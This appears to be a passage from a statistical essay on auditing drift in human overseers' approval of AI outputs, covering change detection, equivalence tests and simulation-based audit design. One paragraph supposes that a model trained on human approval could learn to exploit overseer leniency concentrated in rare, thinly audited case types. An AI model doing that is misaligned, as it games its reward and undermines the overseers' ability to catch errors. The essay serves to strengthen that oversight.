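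Its performance also depends on which version the auditor uses. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, print a formula with (n/N)(1 − n/N) under the square root in place of pₙ(1 − pₙ), and apply it to the smallest fifth of the p-values. With ten types, that means two p-values. The smallest can contribute at most 1.05 to this version, but the 5% threshold is about 1.29. An alarm therefore depends entirely on whether the second-smallest p-value is below about 0.037. If only one type has drifted, the second-smallest p-value comes from a type that hasn't, and the test signals at most 29% of the time, however large the drift. (The simulations in the same paper probably used a different version. They report a threshold of 9.93 for 100 p-values, and the printed formula cannot exceed 5 in that case.)

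The auditor has to choose one of these statistics in advance. A sensible compromise is to allot half of the 5% to the overall mean and half to the ten separate types. This raises the minimum detectable shift from 4.2 to 4.6 points for the overall rate and from about 12 to 13 points for a single type, but it lets the audit detect both patterns.

### Watching each type over time

Detecting a shift of less than 12 points in one case type takes more rounds. Engineers who monitor many sensors face a similar problem, called multi-stream change detection. Each sensor produces a stream of measurements, and a fault may affect only a few streams. In an audit, each case type is a stream with one approval rate per round.

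Gong and his co-authors simulated 100 independent streams, some of which shift at the same moment, with false alarms about 5,000 observations apart. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm. The sum of log p-values gives equal weight to the evidence from every stream, much as the sum of squares does. Yao Xie and David Siegmund's mixture rule also adds up the streams, but it assumes in advance that only about a tenth of them have changed, so streams with weak evidence contribute less.

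| Streams that shift | Smallest p-value | Sum of log p-values | Higher criticism | Mixture rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 | 613 | 16.3 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

(The shift appears to be one standard deviation. The paper's notation implies about three, but its results closely match earlier ones for a shift of one.)

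When only one of the 100 streams changes, the simple sum takes more than 30 times as long to raise the alarm as the smallest p-value, because noise from the 99 unchanged streams obscures the signal. The sum is faster when half of the streams change. Another rule in the comparison raises the alarm using Benjamini-Hochberg limits. This method may identify more of the changed types, but its delays are within 0.1 observations of those for the smallest p-value in every row.

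*Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data* (Chan, 2015) reports the same trade-off between watching the largest statistic and summing a CUSUM for each stream. When one stream out of 100 changed, the largest statistic took 25.5 observations to detect the change and the sum took 53.2. With five changed streams, both took about 15.5, and with all 100 changed, the largest statistic took 7.2 and the sum 3.0. Chan's rule, which gives little weight to streams with weak evidence, came close to the better of the two methods or beat both, however many streams changed.

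Another possible advantage of summing a separate CUSUM for each stream is that the streams can change at different times. For example, overseers might become more lenient about medical advice in spring and about legal advice in autumn. The new rule assumes a common starting time, but when Chan simulated staggered changes of four sizes, one setting of the rule was at least as fast as the plain sum for every size. For a shift of one standard deviation, it took 10.4 observations and the sum took 11.9.

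These studies are only a rough guide for an audit with ten types, because their theorems describe what happens as the number of streams grows without limit. Chan calls even 100 streams "relatively small". Chan's theory separates two situations at a sharp boundary, where the number of changed streams equals the natural logarithm of the average run length. For an average of 465 rounds between false alarms, that is about six streams. Below the boundary, the delay is roughly that of a CUSUM on a single changed stream, divided by the number of changed streams. *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (Huang, 2023) sharpens this result.

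The total number of streams does not affect this delay, so the theory shows no special gain from methods designed for sparse changes when six or fewer of ten types have changed. Huang's rule has the best possible delay at every level of sparsity in the limit, and in simulations with 100 streams its delay was within one observation of Chan's for most settings. Gong and colleagues tested, on 10,000 streams, a related rule that uses the same scoring formula. When one stream changed, this rule took 871 observations to detect it, while a rule based on the smallest p-value took 26. Auditors therefore still need to simulate their own design, even when a theorem shows that a rule is optimal.

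With so few types, ten separate CUSUM charts are a reasonable choice. After subtracting the average of the other nine types, one round's result for a single type has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Each chart's threshold must rise from 5 to about 7.3 to keep false alarms across all ten charts about 465 rounds apart. If raters become 2.3 points more lenient about one type and stay that way, the chart for that type would signal after about 15 rounds on average. A single chart of the overall approval rate would take about 250 rounds, which is not much better than its 470 rounds when nothing has changed. For a shift of 4.6 points in one type, the averages are about 5 rounds and 100 rounds.

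*Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (Halme, Veeravalli and Koivunen, 2024) studied 5 to 50 streams, which is closer to the number in an audit. Its method estimates the shift in each stream and then moves every estimate part of the way towards the average. One simulation varied how many of 20 streams changed while keeping the total size of the change fixed. A standard GLR test detected the change faster when very few streams changed, and the new method was faster when about 40% or more did. With only five streams, all of which changed, the two performed about equally. An audit with ten types of case falls between these two simulations, so any advantage from the new method is probably small.

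All of these simulations treat the streams as independent, but case types in an audit share raters and shocks that affect a whole round. The auditor therefore has to check the false-alarm rate by simulation, even after subtracting the average of the other types.

### How many of 2,571 annotators would drift by chance?

Testing many raters creates the same problem as testing many case types. CIFAR-10H, the public set of photograph labels that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* draws on, shows how large the problem can be. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues paid 2,571 online workers to sort 200 images each, 20 from each of ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. Workers also got an obvious image after every 20 as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 who scored below 75% on these.

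*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* compares each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the second 100. It identifies 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. With 2,571 workers, some large falls would happen by chance.

The average accuracy was 94.9%. If every worker had exactly this chance of getting each image right throughout, the number of errors in each half would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the difference between the halves would have a standard deviation of about 3.1. The exact binomial probability of at least 11 more errors in the second half would be 0.046%, so we would expect about 1.2 of the 2,571 workers to show such an increase by chance. The 18 observed therefore look like strong evidence that some workers got worse.

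However, workers are not equally accurate, and less accurate workers have noisier scores. Suppose that 90% of them are right 96% of the time and the other 10% are right 85% of the time, which gives the same average. A worker in the less accurate group has about a 1.9% chance of a fall of more than 10 points. The expected number of such falls rises to about five, nearly all from that group. A more extreme mixture, with 13% of workers at 70% accuracy and the rest near 99%, would produce all 18 by chance, though it is hard to believe so many workers were that careless.

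Nine of the 18 also failed the attention checks and are among the 14 workers whom Peterson and colleagues excluded. Some of these were close to random guessing for most of the session. The other nine falls were among the 2,557 workers who passed. If about five were expected by chance, nine or more would happen roughly 7% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of drift among attentive workers, unless their accuracy varied little.

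The auditor can shuffle each worker's 200 answers many times and count how many large falls appear by chance, which avoids having to guess how accuracy varies. Shuffling keeps each worker's overall accuracy but removes any real trend. A simpler check is to count the workers whose accuracy rose by more than 10 points, since chance produces as many large rises as large falls, whatever the mixture of workers. Practice could also cause some rises, which would make this check too cautious.

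An individual worker's record can still be convincing evidence of a temporary lapse. One worker who passed nine of the ten attention checks was right on only about 15% of a stretch of around 20 images, and then recovered. A worker with a constant 95% accuracy would almost never have such a stretch, even among the hundreds of thousands of possible stretches in the data. Other workers did well on the same images, so unusually hard images don't explain the lapse.

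Judgments of AI outputs are likely to be much noisier. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which tests ways of combining labels from several people, calls the agreement in CIFAR-10H "unrealistically high" because the images are easy. If workers had been right 80% of the time, chance alone would have produced about 80 falls of more than 10 points. In an audit with only 20 raters, testing each one at the 5% level gives about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed, even if none has.

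### Types nobody defined in advance

The auditor chose the ten case types by guessing how overseers' standards might change. Drift could be confined to a different group of cases, such as answers that cite a study or answers that express sympathy before giving bad advice. The auditor can search for such patterns after the later round, but a search will find apparent patterns even if there is no drift.

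Suppose the auditor ranks all 200 cases by how much their approval rates rose and groups the top 20 together. With the values used so far, a single case's average change has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the top 20 would show an average rise of about 24 points even if the average change across all such cases were zero. An imaginative auditor, or an AI system asked to explain the pattern, could probably find something these 20 cases have in common.

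More disciplined searches can also produce false alarms. An auditor who labels every case with 30 yes-or-no features and tests each feature at the 5% level has up to about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Combining the features in pairs gives 435 groups, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the minimum detectable shift for a group of 20 cases from about 12 to 15.5 points.

One solution is to search for the group in one half of the cases and test it on the other half. The auditor writes down a rule for the group, such as "answers that cite a study", and applies it to the held-back half in a single test, which needs no correction. If that half contains 10 matching cases, the standard error is about 4.5 points and the minimum detectable shift is 12.7 points. This test can detect smaller shifts than one corrected for 435 groups, but only if the search finds the right group.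 It may not, because a real shift of 12.7 points is about 2.8 standard errors in the search half, and the largest of several hundred chance results may be just as big.

The held-back data need to be different cases. If the auditor splits the raters into two groups instead, both groups judge the same cases, so a quirk of those cases can appear in both halves. Waiting for another round does not solve the problem either, because the search tends to pick cases with unusually strict baseline verdicts, and about half of the false 24-point rise would reappear in the next comparison with that baseline. Held-back cases give a fair test if they include enough of the suspected kind.

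### Sharing information between types

Like changes measured at the moment of a chart's alarm, the shifts in types that stand out are usually exaggerated. Partial pooling corrects for this. In a hierarchical model, each type has its own true shift, and these true shifts vary around an average. The estimate for a type is:

*average shift + w × (measured shift − average shift)*

The weight w is the variance of the true shifts divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. It is close to 1 when most of the differences between types are real, so each type's estimate stays close to its own result, and it falls toward 0 as noise explains more of those differences.

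The James-Stein estimator, which Halme and colleagues use, works out the weight from the data. For K types it is:

*w = 1 − (K − 3)/S*

S is the sum of the squared distances of the measured shifts from their average, with each distance measured in standard errors. In the invented results S is 29.5, so w is 1 − 7/29.5, or about 0.76. The estimate shrinks from +11.2 to +8.7 points for medical advice, from −9.2 to −6.9 for political persuasion, and from +8.3 to +6.5 for legal advice.

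With four or more types and normally distributed errors, partial pooling has a smaller expected total squared error than the raw results, whatever the true shifts are. But its estimate for any one type can be worse. If raters have become 12 points more lenient about medical advice and haven't changed otherwise, partial pooling will typically estimate the medical shift at about 8 points. It is therefore useful for estimating the sizes of several shifts, but the separate tests are better for detecting a change in one type.

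### Types with few audit cases, or none

So far, every type has had 20 cases. An auditor might instead choose cases in proportion to how often each type comes up in overseers' daily work, which gives the best picture of that work as a whole. A type that makes up 2.5% of the work would then have only five of the 200 cases.

| Cases of this type | Standard error | Minimum detectable shift (ten tests, Bonferroni) |
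|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 points | 23 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 12 points |
| 80 | 1.9 points | 7 points |

Partial pooling makes drift in small types look even smaller. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of zero, a type's own measured shift gets a weight of about 0.7 when the type has 20 cases, but less than 0.4 when it has five. A measured shift of 20 points in the smaller type would become an estimate of less than 8.

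Influence on overseers could concentrate in rare types of case, because overseers get less practice with them and may have fewer precedents to rely on. Someone who wanted to loosen the standards and knew roughly what the audit contained would also do best to target the topics with the fewest cases. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, a model could come to exploit leniency in a small area that barely affects the audit result.

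The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the number of cases for each type according to how much harm a change could do, as well as how common the type is. Raising a rare type from 5 cases to 20 nearly halves the minimum detectable shift for that type and adds 300 verdicts a round to the example audit, or 7.5% more work. The auditor then weights each type by its share of everyday work to estimate the change in that work. Keeping the cases and their topics confidential also makes the gaps harder to exploit.

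The audit gives no information about a type of case it doesn't include. Suppose 10% of overseers' work is now deciding whether to approve actions by AI agents, which barely existed when the auditor froze the set. If overseers become 30 points more lenient about these actions, their overall approval rate at work rises by 3 points while the audit shows no change. A hierarchical model can still estimate drift in the missing type, but only by assuming that the type resembles those in the audit, which is what the auditor needs to find out.

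If an audit omits a type of case, the auditor can detect drift on it only by collecting new verdicts. Each year, the auditor can compare the audit's case types with a random sample of recent work and add cases of any missing type, but these will reveal only drift that happens after they are added. If the developer has kept old outputs of the missing type and each overseer's original verdicts on them, the same overseers can judge a random selection again. The original verdicts provide a baseline from before the auditor noticed the omission.

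## What an audit without an alarm can rule out

An audit that ends without an alarm may not support a developer's claim that its overseers have not drifted. If five raters repeated 20 cases, the standard error would be 5.4 points under the variances assumed for the example audit, and the test would miss a real shift of 5 points about 85% of the time.

An audit that detects no drift gives only a test result, and concluding that the overseers are unlikely to have drifted by more than 5 points requires separate evidence. Researchers often confuse these two claims. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles, almost all of which based that conclusion only on a nonsignificant result.

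The confusion also favours weak audits, because a developer that collects fewer verdicts is less likely to see an alarm. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, note that many people want to reverse the usual burden of proof in areas such as product safety and environmental impact, so that the party claiming there is no serious effect would have to show it.

### Power calculated after the result

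When an audit raises no alarm, people often calculate "observed power", the power the test would have if the true shift equalled the measured one. They argue that high observed power without an alarm means there is probably no drift.

Hoenig and Heisey show that this fails because observed power depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. In the example audit, a measured shift of 1.5 points is one standard error from zero and has an observed power of 17%, while a measured shift of 2.5 points has an observed power of 38%. The larger shift has higher observed power but is also stronger evidence of drift. In a test like this one, a non-significant result can never have observed power much above 50%.

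The absence of an alarm does not show that the true shift is smaller than the minimum detectable shift, which is 4.2 points in the example audit. Suppose the audit measured a shift of 2.9 points, just short of the alarm threshold. The 95% interval then runs from about 0 to 5.8 points, so a true shift of 5.8 points is compatible with the result, even though a shift that large would set off the alarm in 97% of audits. Power is calculated over all the results an audit might produce, so it does not take into account the result the auditor observed.

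*The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that critics distinguish too sharply between power calculated before a study and power calculated after it, since the estimates used in planning may be just as uncertain. This is a fair warning about planning, and an auditor can reasonably use the standard error from a finished audit to calculate the next audit's power to detect a 5-point shift. But to interpret the finished audit, the auditor needs only its confidence interval.

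### Confidence bounds and two one-sided tests

To support a claim that drift is small, the auditor first chooses a tolerance, the largest net shift that would be acceptable. Here it is 5 points in either direction. The auditor then tries to reject two possibilities:

- The true shift is +5 points or more.
- The true shift is −5 points or less.

The auditor tests two null hypotheses: that the shift is beyond the tolerance in one direction, and that it is beyond the tolerance in the other. Each gets a one-sided test at the 5% level. If both tests reject, the auditor can claim that the shift is within the tolerance. This method is called equivalence testing by two one-sided tests, or TOST. It comes from drug research, where manufacturers use it to show that a generic drug behaves like the original.

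The auditor can do the same calculation with confidence bounds. The measured shift plus or minus 1.645 standard errors gives a 90% interval, which has to lie entirely between −5 and +5. An auditor worried only about leniency just needs the upper bound to be below +5.

With a 90% interval, the error rate is still at most 5%, because the true shift cannot be both above +5 and below −5, so only one of the two tests can falsely reject. Berger and Hsu (1996) warn in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* that this match between a 5% test and a 90% interval does not hold for every kind of interval, but it does hold for the symmetric ones used here.

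Lakens gives an example that involves moral judgment. An early study reported that people who had seen organic food judged moral wrongs more harshly. A replication with 184 people found average ratings of 5.22 with organic food and 5.25 without, on a seven-point scale. The tests rejected a difference of 0.384 points or more in either direction, with a larger p-value of 0.004. (The article derives a bound of 0.48 standard deviations, which would be 0.43 points instead of 0.384. The wider bound would be easier to satisfy, so the conclusion stands.)

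In the example audit, the overall standard error is 1.5 points, so the 90% interval extends about 2.5 points on either side of the measured shift. The auditor can claim that the overall shift is within 5 points if the measured shift is between −2.5 and +2.5. If nothing has changed, the measured shift falls in that range about 91% of the time.

An equivalence test and an ordinary drift test can combine in four ways:

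| Measured shift | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Drift detected? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 1.5 | −2.3 to 3.5 | −1.9 to 3.1 | No | Yes |
| +6.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 to 8.9 | 3.5 to 8.5 | Yes | Not shown |
| +1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | Yes | Yes |
| +2.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 to 5.7 | 0.3 to 5.3 | No | Not shown |

The result in the third row would require a much larger audit. In that row, the audit raises an alarm and still gives a reassuring bound, which is possible because a shift can be real but too small to matter. The last row is the undetermined result that developers are most likely to misreport as "no drift".

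For a single case type, the standard error is 3.3 points. Even if the measured shift is zero, the 90% interval runs from −5.4 to +5.4 points, which is wider than the tolerance, so no result for that type can support the 5-point claim.

The smallest tolerance that an audit can support with 80% power, if nothing has changed, is:

*smallest tolerance ≈ (1.645 + 1.282) × standard error ≈ 2.93 × standard error*

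The second number is 1.282 instead of the usual 0.84 because chance can push the measured shift too far in either direction, so each direction is assigned half of the 20% failure rate. The smallest tolerance is 4.4 points for the overall rate and 9.7 points for one type. These are slightly larger than the minimum detectable shifts, so an equivalence test needs about 9% more data for its tolerance to be as small as the shift an ordinary test can detect.

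Power falls quickly as the true shift grows from zero. With a true shift of 2 points, which is well within the tolerance, the example audit would support the claim only 64% of the time. With a shift of 3 points, it would do so 38% of the time.

The standard error of 1.5 points applies to the shift between two particular rounds, including any round shocks. For a claim about lasting standards, shocks of the size assumed earlier raise it to 2.1 points, and the chance of supporting a 5-point claim falls to just over half. Averaging four rounds at each end lowers the standard error to about 1.1 points, which is more than low enough for that claim. After ten rounds, the auditor can also bound the rate of drift. If the fitted slope is zero, its 90% interval excludes a steady drift of more than about 0.27 points a round, or 1.1 points a year, provided the panel's standards do not wander at random.

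Anything that makes real shifts look smaller produces false reassurance in an equivalence test, rather than the missed alarm it would produce in a drift test. For example, if raters repeat 30% of their earlier verdicts from memory and the true shift is 5 points, the audit would wrongly support equivalence about 39% of the time instead of 5%. A set full of clear-cut cases has a similar effect. An auditor who plans to claim equivalence therefore has to leave longer gaps between rounds and state which cases the tolerance applies to.

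### Claiming that every type is within tolerance

A true claim about the overall shift can mislead when one category has shifted much more. If raters became 12 points more lenient on medical advice alone, the example audit would still support the 5-point overall claim about 81% of the time.

A developer might therefore want to claim that all ten types are within tolerance. Unlike ten tests for drift, ten equivalence tests need no Bonferroni correction if the developer makes this claim only when all ten pass. If the claim is false, at least one type has shifted beyond the tolerance. That type passes its own test at most 5% of the time, so the chance of a false claim cannot exceed 5%.

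Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. When success on any one test is enough, the procedure is a union-intersection test, and each test needs a stricter significance level, as *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) explains. TOST is an intersection-union test because both of its tests must succeed.

Requiring both tests to succeed reduces power. Two independent tests that each have 80% power will both succeed only 64% of the time. Offen, in *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, a report from a pharmaceutical industry team, warns that such a requirement can substantially reduce the power of drug trials, depending on how closely the results are correlated.

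The example audit cannot support a 5-point claim about every type. With a tolerance of 10 points, each type would pass about 83% of the time if nothing had changed, but all ten would pass only about 17% of the time. To support a claim about all ten types with 80% power, the audit would need a tolerance of about 13 points. Supporting the 5-point claim with the same power would require roughly 39 raters and 1,540 cases, or 15 times as many verdicts in each round.

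A developer that does not have the resources to do this could make the claim for two or three high-risk types and publish the intervals for the rest. It should choose those types before seeing which ones pass.

### Setting the tolerance

Five points is only an example. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a bound use the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. This can work in a field where no one can say how large an effect must be to matter, but it suits an audit badly because a developer that paid for fewer raters would get a looser tolerance and could pass just as easily.

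A better way to choose the tolerance is to start from how the verdicts are used. Suppose that nine overseers vote independently on whether to approve an output, and each has a 40% chance of approving it. A majority then approves it 27% of the time. If each overseer's chance of approving rises to 45%, the majority's rises to 38%. A 5-point shift in individual verdicts therefore produces an 11-point shift in the majority decision, so a developer that can accept only a 5-point change in borderline decisions needs a tolerance of about 2 points for individual verdicts.

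When the verdicts train a model, the developer can find the tolerance by experiment. The developer trains one copy of the model on the baseline verdicts and another on the same verdicts with some rejections changed to approvals, then compares how often the two models give unacceptable answers. If 40% of the verdicts are rejections, changing one in eight of them produces a 5-point shift. The developer repeats the experiment with smaller and larger shifts, and the tolerance is the largest shift whose effect on the model is acceptable. Real leniency may be concentrated in a few types, so choosing the rejections at random would probably understate the harm. The developer should also try changing verdicts on one type only.

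A tolerance for drift could also be based on past disagreement among raters. If raters' approval rates on the same cases have a standard deviation of 10 points, two panels of 20 raters from the same pool will typically differ by about 3 points. A developer that treats those panels as interchangeable already accepts differences of that size. However, differences between randomly chosen panels tend to average out over the years, whereas drift accumulates because it continues in one direction. Existing disagreement may also be harmful. A tolerance based on it would grow if overseers became less consistent, and inconsistency is not a good reason to accept more drift.

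The tolerance should apply to the total shift from the original baseline. If it instead allowed a shift of 5 points from the year before, verdicts could drift 20 points in four years. Shifts toward strictness and leniency may also need different limits. For requests about weapons, for example, a developer might accept 5 points of extra strictness but only 2 points of extra leniency.

### Weighing costs instead of testing

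The tolerance treats a shift of 4.9 points as harmless and one of 5.1 as unacceptable, and the 5% level sets the risk of error regardless of how serious an error would be. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that this approach is wrong when a study is meant to reach a decision. An auditor following his method would combine the audit's data with earlier knowledge to express beliefs about the true shift as a probability distribution. The auditor would also assign a loss to each action for every possible shift, then choose the action with the lower expected loss.

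In the simplest version, missing a shift of more than 5 points is M times as bad as a needless investigation. Investigating is then the better choice whenever the probability of such a shift exceeds 1/(M + 1). The table applies this rule to the example audit, assuming the auditor had no strong expectations beforehand.

| Cost of a missed shift, relative to a needless investigation | Investigate if the probability exceeds | Measured shift at which this happens |
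|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | 3.7 points |
| 19 times | 5% | 2.5 points |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.5 points |

The middle row has the same threshold as TOST. Lindley uses this match to argue that TOST already contains a loss function, though its users may not know it. They act as if a false claim were 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, with the loss jumping at exactly 5 points.

He prefers a loss that changes smoothly. With a tolerance of 5 points, the version in his worked example becomes:

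*loss from declaring the shift acceptable = 0.95 − e^(−θ²/2c²)*

Here θ is the true shift and c is about 15.6 points. The loss is −0.05 (a small gain) when there is no shift, zero at 5 points, and close to 0.95 for very large shifts. In Lindley's example, where the standard error is a fifth of the tolerance, this rule accepts measured values up to 98% of the tolerance, compared with about two-thirds for TOST. In the example audit, the limits would be 4.8 points for this rule and 2.5 points for TOST.

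The difference comes almost entirely from the loss function, which penalizes large shifts very lightly. At a true shift of 10 points, twice the tolerance, the loss is only 2.7 times the gain from clearing a panel that hasn't changed. Lindley thought that the smooth curve probably gave too little weight to uncertainty and that TOST gave it too much. He suggested something in between and left the choice to the people who would bear the consequences of the decision.

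A Bayesian calculation can also give an answer when TOST is inconclusive. For a single case type with a measured shift of zero, TOST does not establish that the true shift is within 5 points. With no strong prior expectations, the probability that it exceeds 5 points is about 13%. An auditor could reasonably decide not to investigate that type if doing so would take substantial resources and a missed shift would not be very harmful.

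However, the 13% depends on the prior. If the auditor assumed beforehand that types' true shifts had a standard deviation of 3 points around zero, the probability would fall to about 2%. It would be about 10% under the neutral prior Lindley suggests, which makes the shift equally likely to be inside or outside the tolerance. A developer that wanted a clean result could argue for the 3-point prior, and there is little evidence about real overseers to contradict it.

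Choosing the losses raises a similar difficulty. Lindley defends expected loss as the only sensible method for a single decision-maker, but an audit report has several audiences. The developer pays for a needless investigation, while the public may bear most of the harm from a missed drift. Hoenig and Heisey find the Bayesian approach philosophically attractive but expect most data analysis to remain non-Bayesian. For an outside auditor, the more practical argument for TOST is that others can check its error rate without agreeing on a prior or a set of losses.

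The auditor can report the measured shift, its standard error and the result of a planned equivalence test. A developer deciding whether to retrain its overseers can then combine these figures with its own costs, which it should write down before the results arrive.

### Sizing an audit by simulation

The formulas so far handle one complication at a time. A real audit may combine unequal workloads, departing raters, round shocks and several tests, and simulation can handle all of them together. A computer generates thousands of imaginary audits with a known amount of drift, analyses each one as the auditor plans to, and counts how often it finds the drift.

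Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, applied this approach to the evaluation of language technology. They collected 117 comparisons, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, in which people had rated the outputs of competing systems. Most of the experiments had at most 100 items, usually with three ratings each. Card and colleagues estimated how much raters and items vary in several large datasets, then simulated new experiments with the same variation. With the high variation typical of these datasets, a design with three raters and 100 items was underpowered unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

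Their simulation has seven inputs: the baseline rating, the effect size, the variation between raters, the variation in how raters respond to the change of system, the same two kinds of variation for items, and the residual. Most of these carry over to an audit if "system" is replaced with "round". An audit also needs an eighth input, the round shock.

Shira Wein and colleagues extended the method in 2023 with a simulator that let ratings vary within each item as well as between items. Homan and colleagues fitted a version to real data, including 107,620 comments that five people each had rated for toxicity, and added an estimate of power. To estimate power in one analysis, they simulated 1,000 experiments and resampled each one 10,000 times to get its p-value. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* tracks individual raters, but the simulator from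 Homan and colleagues does not, so in this respect the 2020 method is closer to what an audit needs. All of this work compares AI models, so an auditor still has to simulate raters whose standards change between rounds.

The procedure for an audit could run as follows.

1. **Run a pilot.** The raters judge the cases twice, a week or two apart. This gives a first flip rate and a table with one change score (+1, −1 or 0) for each rater and case.
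2. **Estimate the variances.** What remains after removing the rater and case averages estimates e². Subtracting e²/C from the variance of the raters' average changes gives a², as before, and subtracting e²/R from the variance of the cases' average changes gives b². A short pilot will probably underestimate a and b, because standards have had little time to diverge, and it cannot measure round shocks at all. The auditor should therefore try several values, such as shocks of 0, 1 and 2 points.
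3. **Build the imaginary raters.** Each rater has a hidden score for each case and approves the case when the score plus some random noise is above zero. In later rounds, the program adds the rater's own change, the case's own change, a round shock and any drift. The auditor adjusts the noise until the simulated flip rate and variances match the pilot. Using hidden scores keeps every chance of approval between 0% and 100%.
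4. **Simulate several kinds of drift.** One set of audits has no drift. Another has a diffuse shift of 5 points across all cases, a third has a concentrated shift of 12 points in one type, and a fourth has a slow drift of half a point a round. The auditor should also include departures and missing verdicts at realistic rates.
5. **Apply the planned tests.** The program runs the overall test, the corrected tests for each type, the trend test and the equivalence test on every imaginary audit, with the same thresholds that the auditor will use on the real one.
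6. **Count the results.** Power is the share of audits that signal the drift in the right direction, which is also how Card and colleagues count it. Signals in the audits without drift give the false-alarm rate. To check the equivalence test, the auditor sets the true shift exactly at the tolerance and confirms that no more than about 5% of audits pass.
7. **Change the design and repeat.** The auditor looks for the cheapest design that still works with pessimistic values for the uncertain inputs.

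With 2,000 simulated audits, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points for an estimated power of 80% and about 0.5 points for an estimated false-alarm rate of 5%. This is precise enough, because the uncertainty about a, b and the round shocks will be much larger.

### Five audits of 40,000 verdicts

The table compares five ways of allocating the 40,000 verdicts that the example audit would collect in ten quarterly rounds. The figures come from the formulas, so a simulation based on pilot data should replace them before anyone commits money.

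The figures assume a flip rate of 20%, a = 5 points, b = 10 points, ten equally weighted case types, no departures and independent errors between rounds. The two detectable-shift columns and the tolerance column compare two rounds and leave out round shocks. The slow-drift column uses all the rounds and includes round shocks of 1.06 points. Detectable shifts and tolerances are in percentage points, at 80% power.

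| Design | Detectable overall shift | Detectable shift in one type | Smallest overall tolerance | Chance of detecting a drift of 0.5 points a round | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example audit: 20 raters, 200 cases, 10 rounds | 4.2 | 12 | 4.4 | 86% | Misses moderate shifts in one type |
| Few raters: 5 raters, 800 cases, 10 rounds | 6.6 | 12 | 6.9 | 63% | Gives weak evidence about other overseers |
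| Many raters: 80 raters with 50 cases each, 400 cases in total, 10 rounds | 2.8 | 10 | 3.0 | 94% | Requires recruiting 60 more people, and says little about each one |
| Two large rounds: 50 raters, 400 cases, first and last quarter only | 2.6 | 7 | 2.7 | 73% | Gives no warning for 27 months |
| One priority type: 20 raters, 83 medical cases and 13 of each other type, 10 rounds | 4.5 | 7 for medical, 15 for others | 4.7 | 83% | Misses large shifts in the other nine types |

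The figures for five raters are optimistic. With a t threshold, the detectable overall shift would be about 8.7 points instead of 6.6. None of the designs can support a 5-point claim about every type.

Two large rounds give the most precise comparison, but they are worse than the example audit at detecting slow drift because a shock to either round can hide it. Concentrating on medical advice weakens the rest of the overall test surprisingly little, and it makes sense when the developer knows which type of case matters most.

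The table counts verdicts but leaves out the cost of recruiting raters. Whether 80 raters are worth that cost depends mainly on how much the change varies from rater to rater. If a were 2 points instead of 5, the detectable overall shift would be 3.0 points with 20 raters and 2.5 with 80, and few auditors would hire 60 more people to detect a shift half a point smaller.
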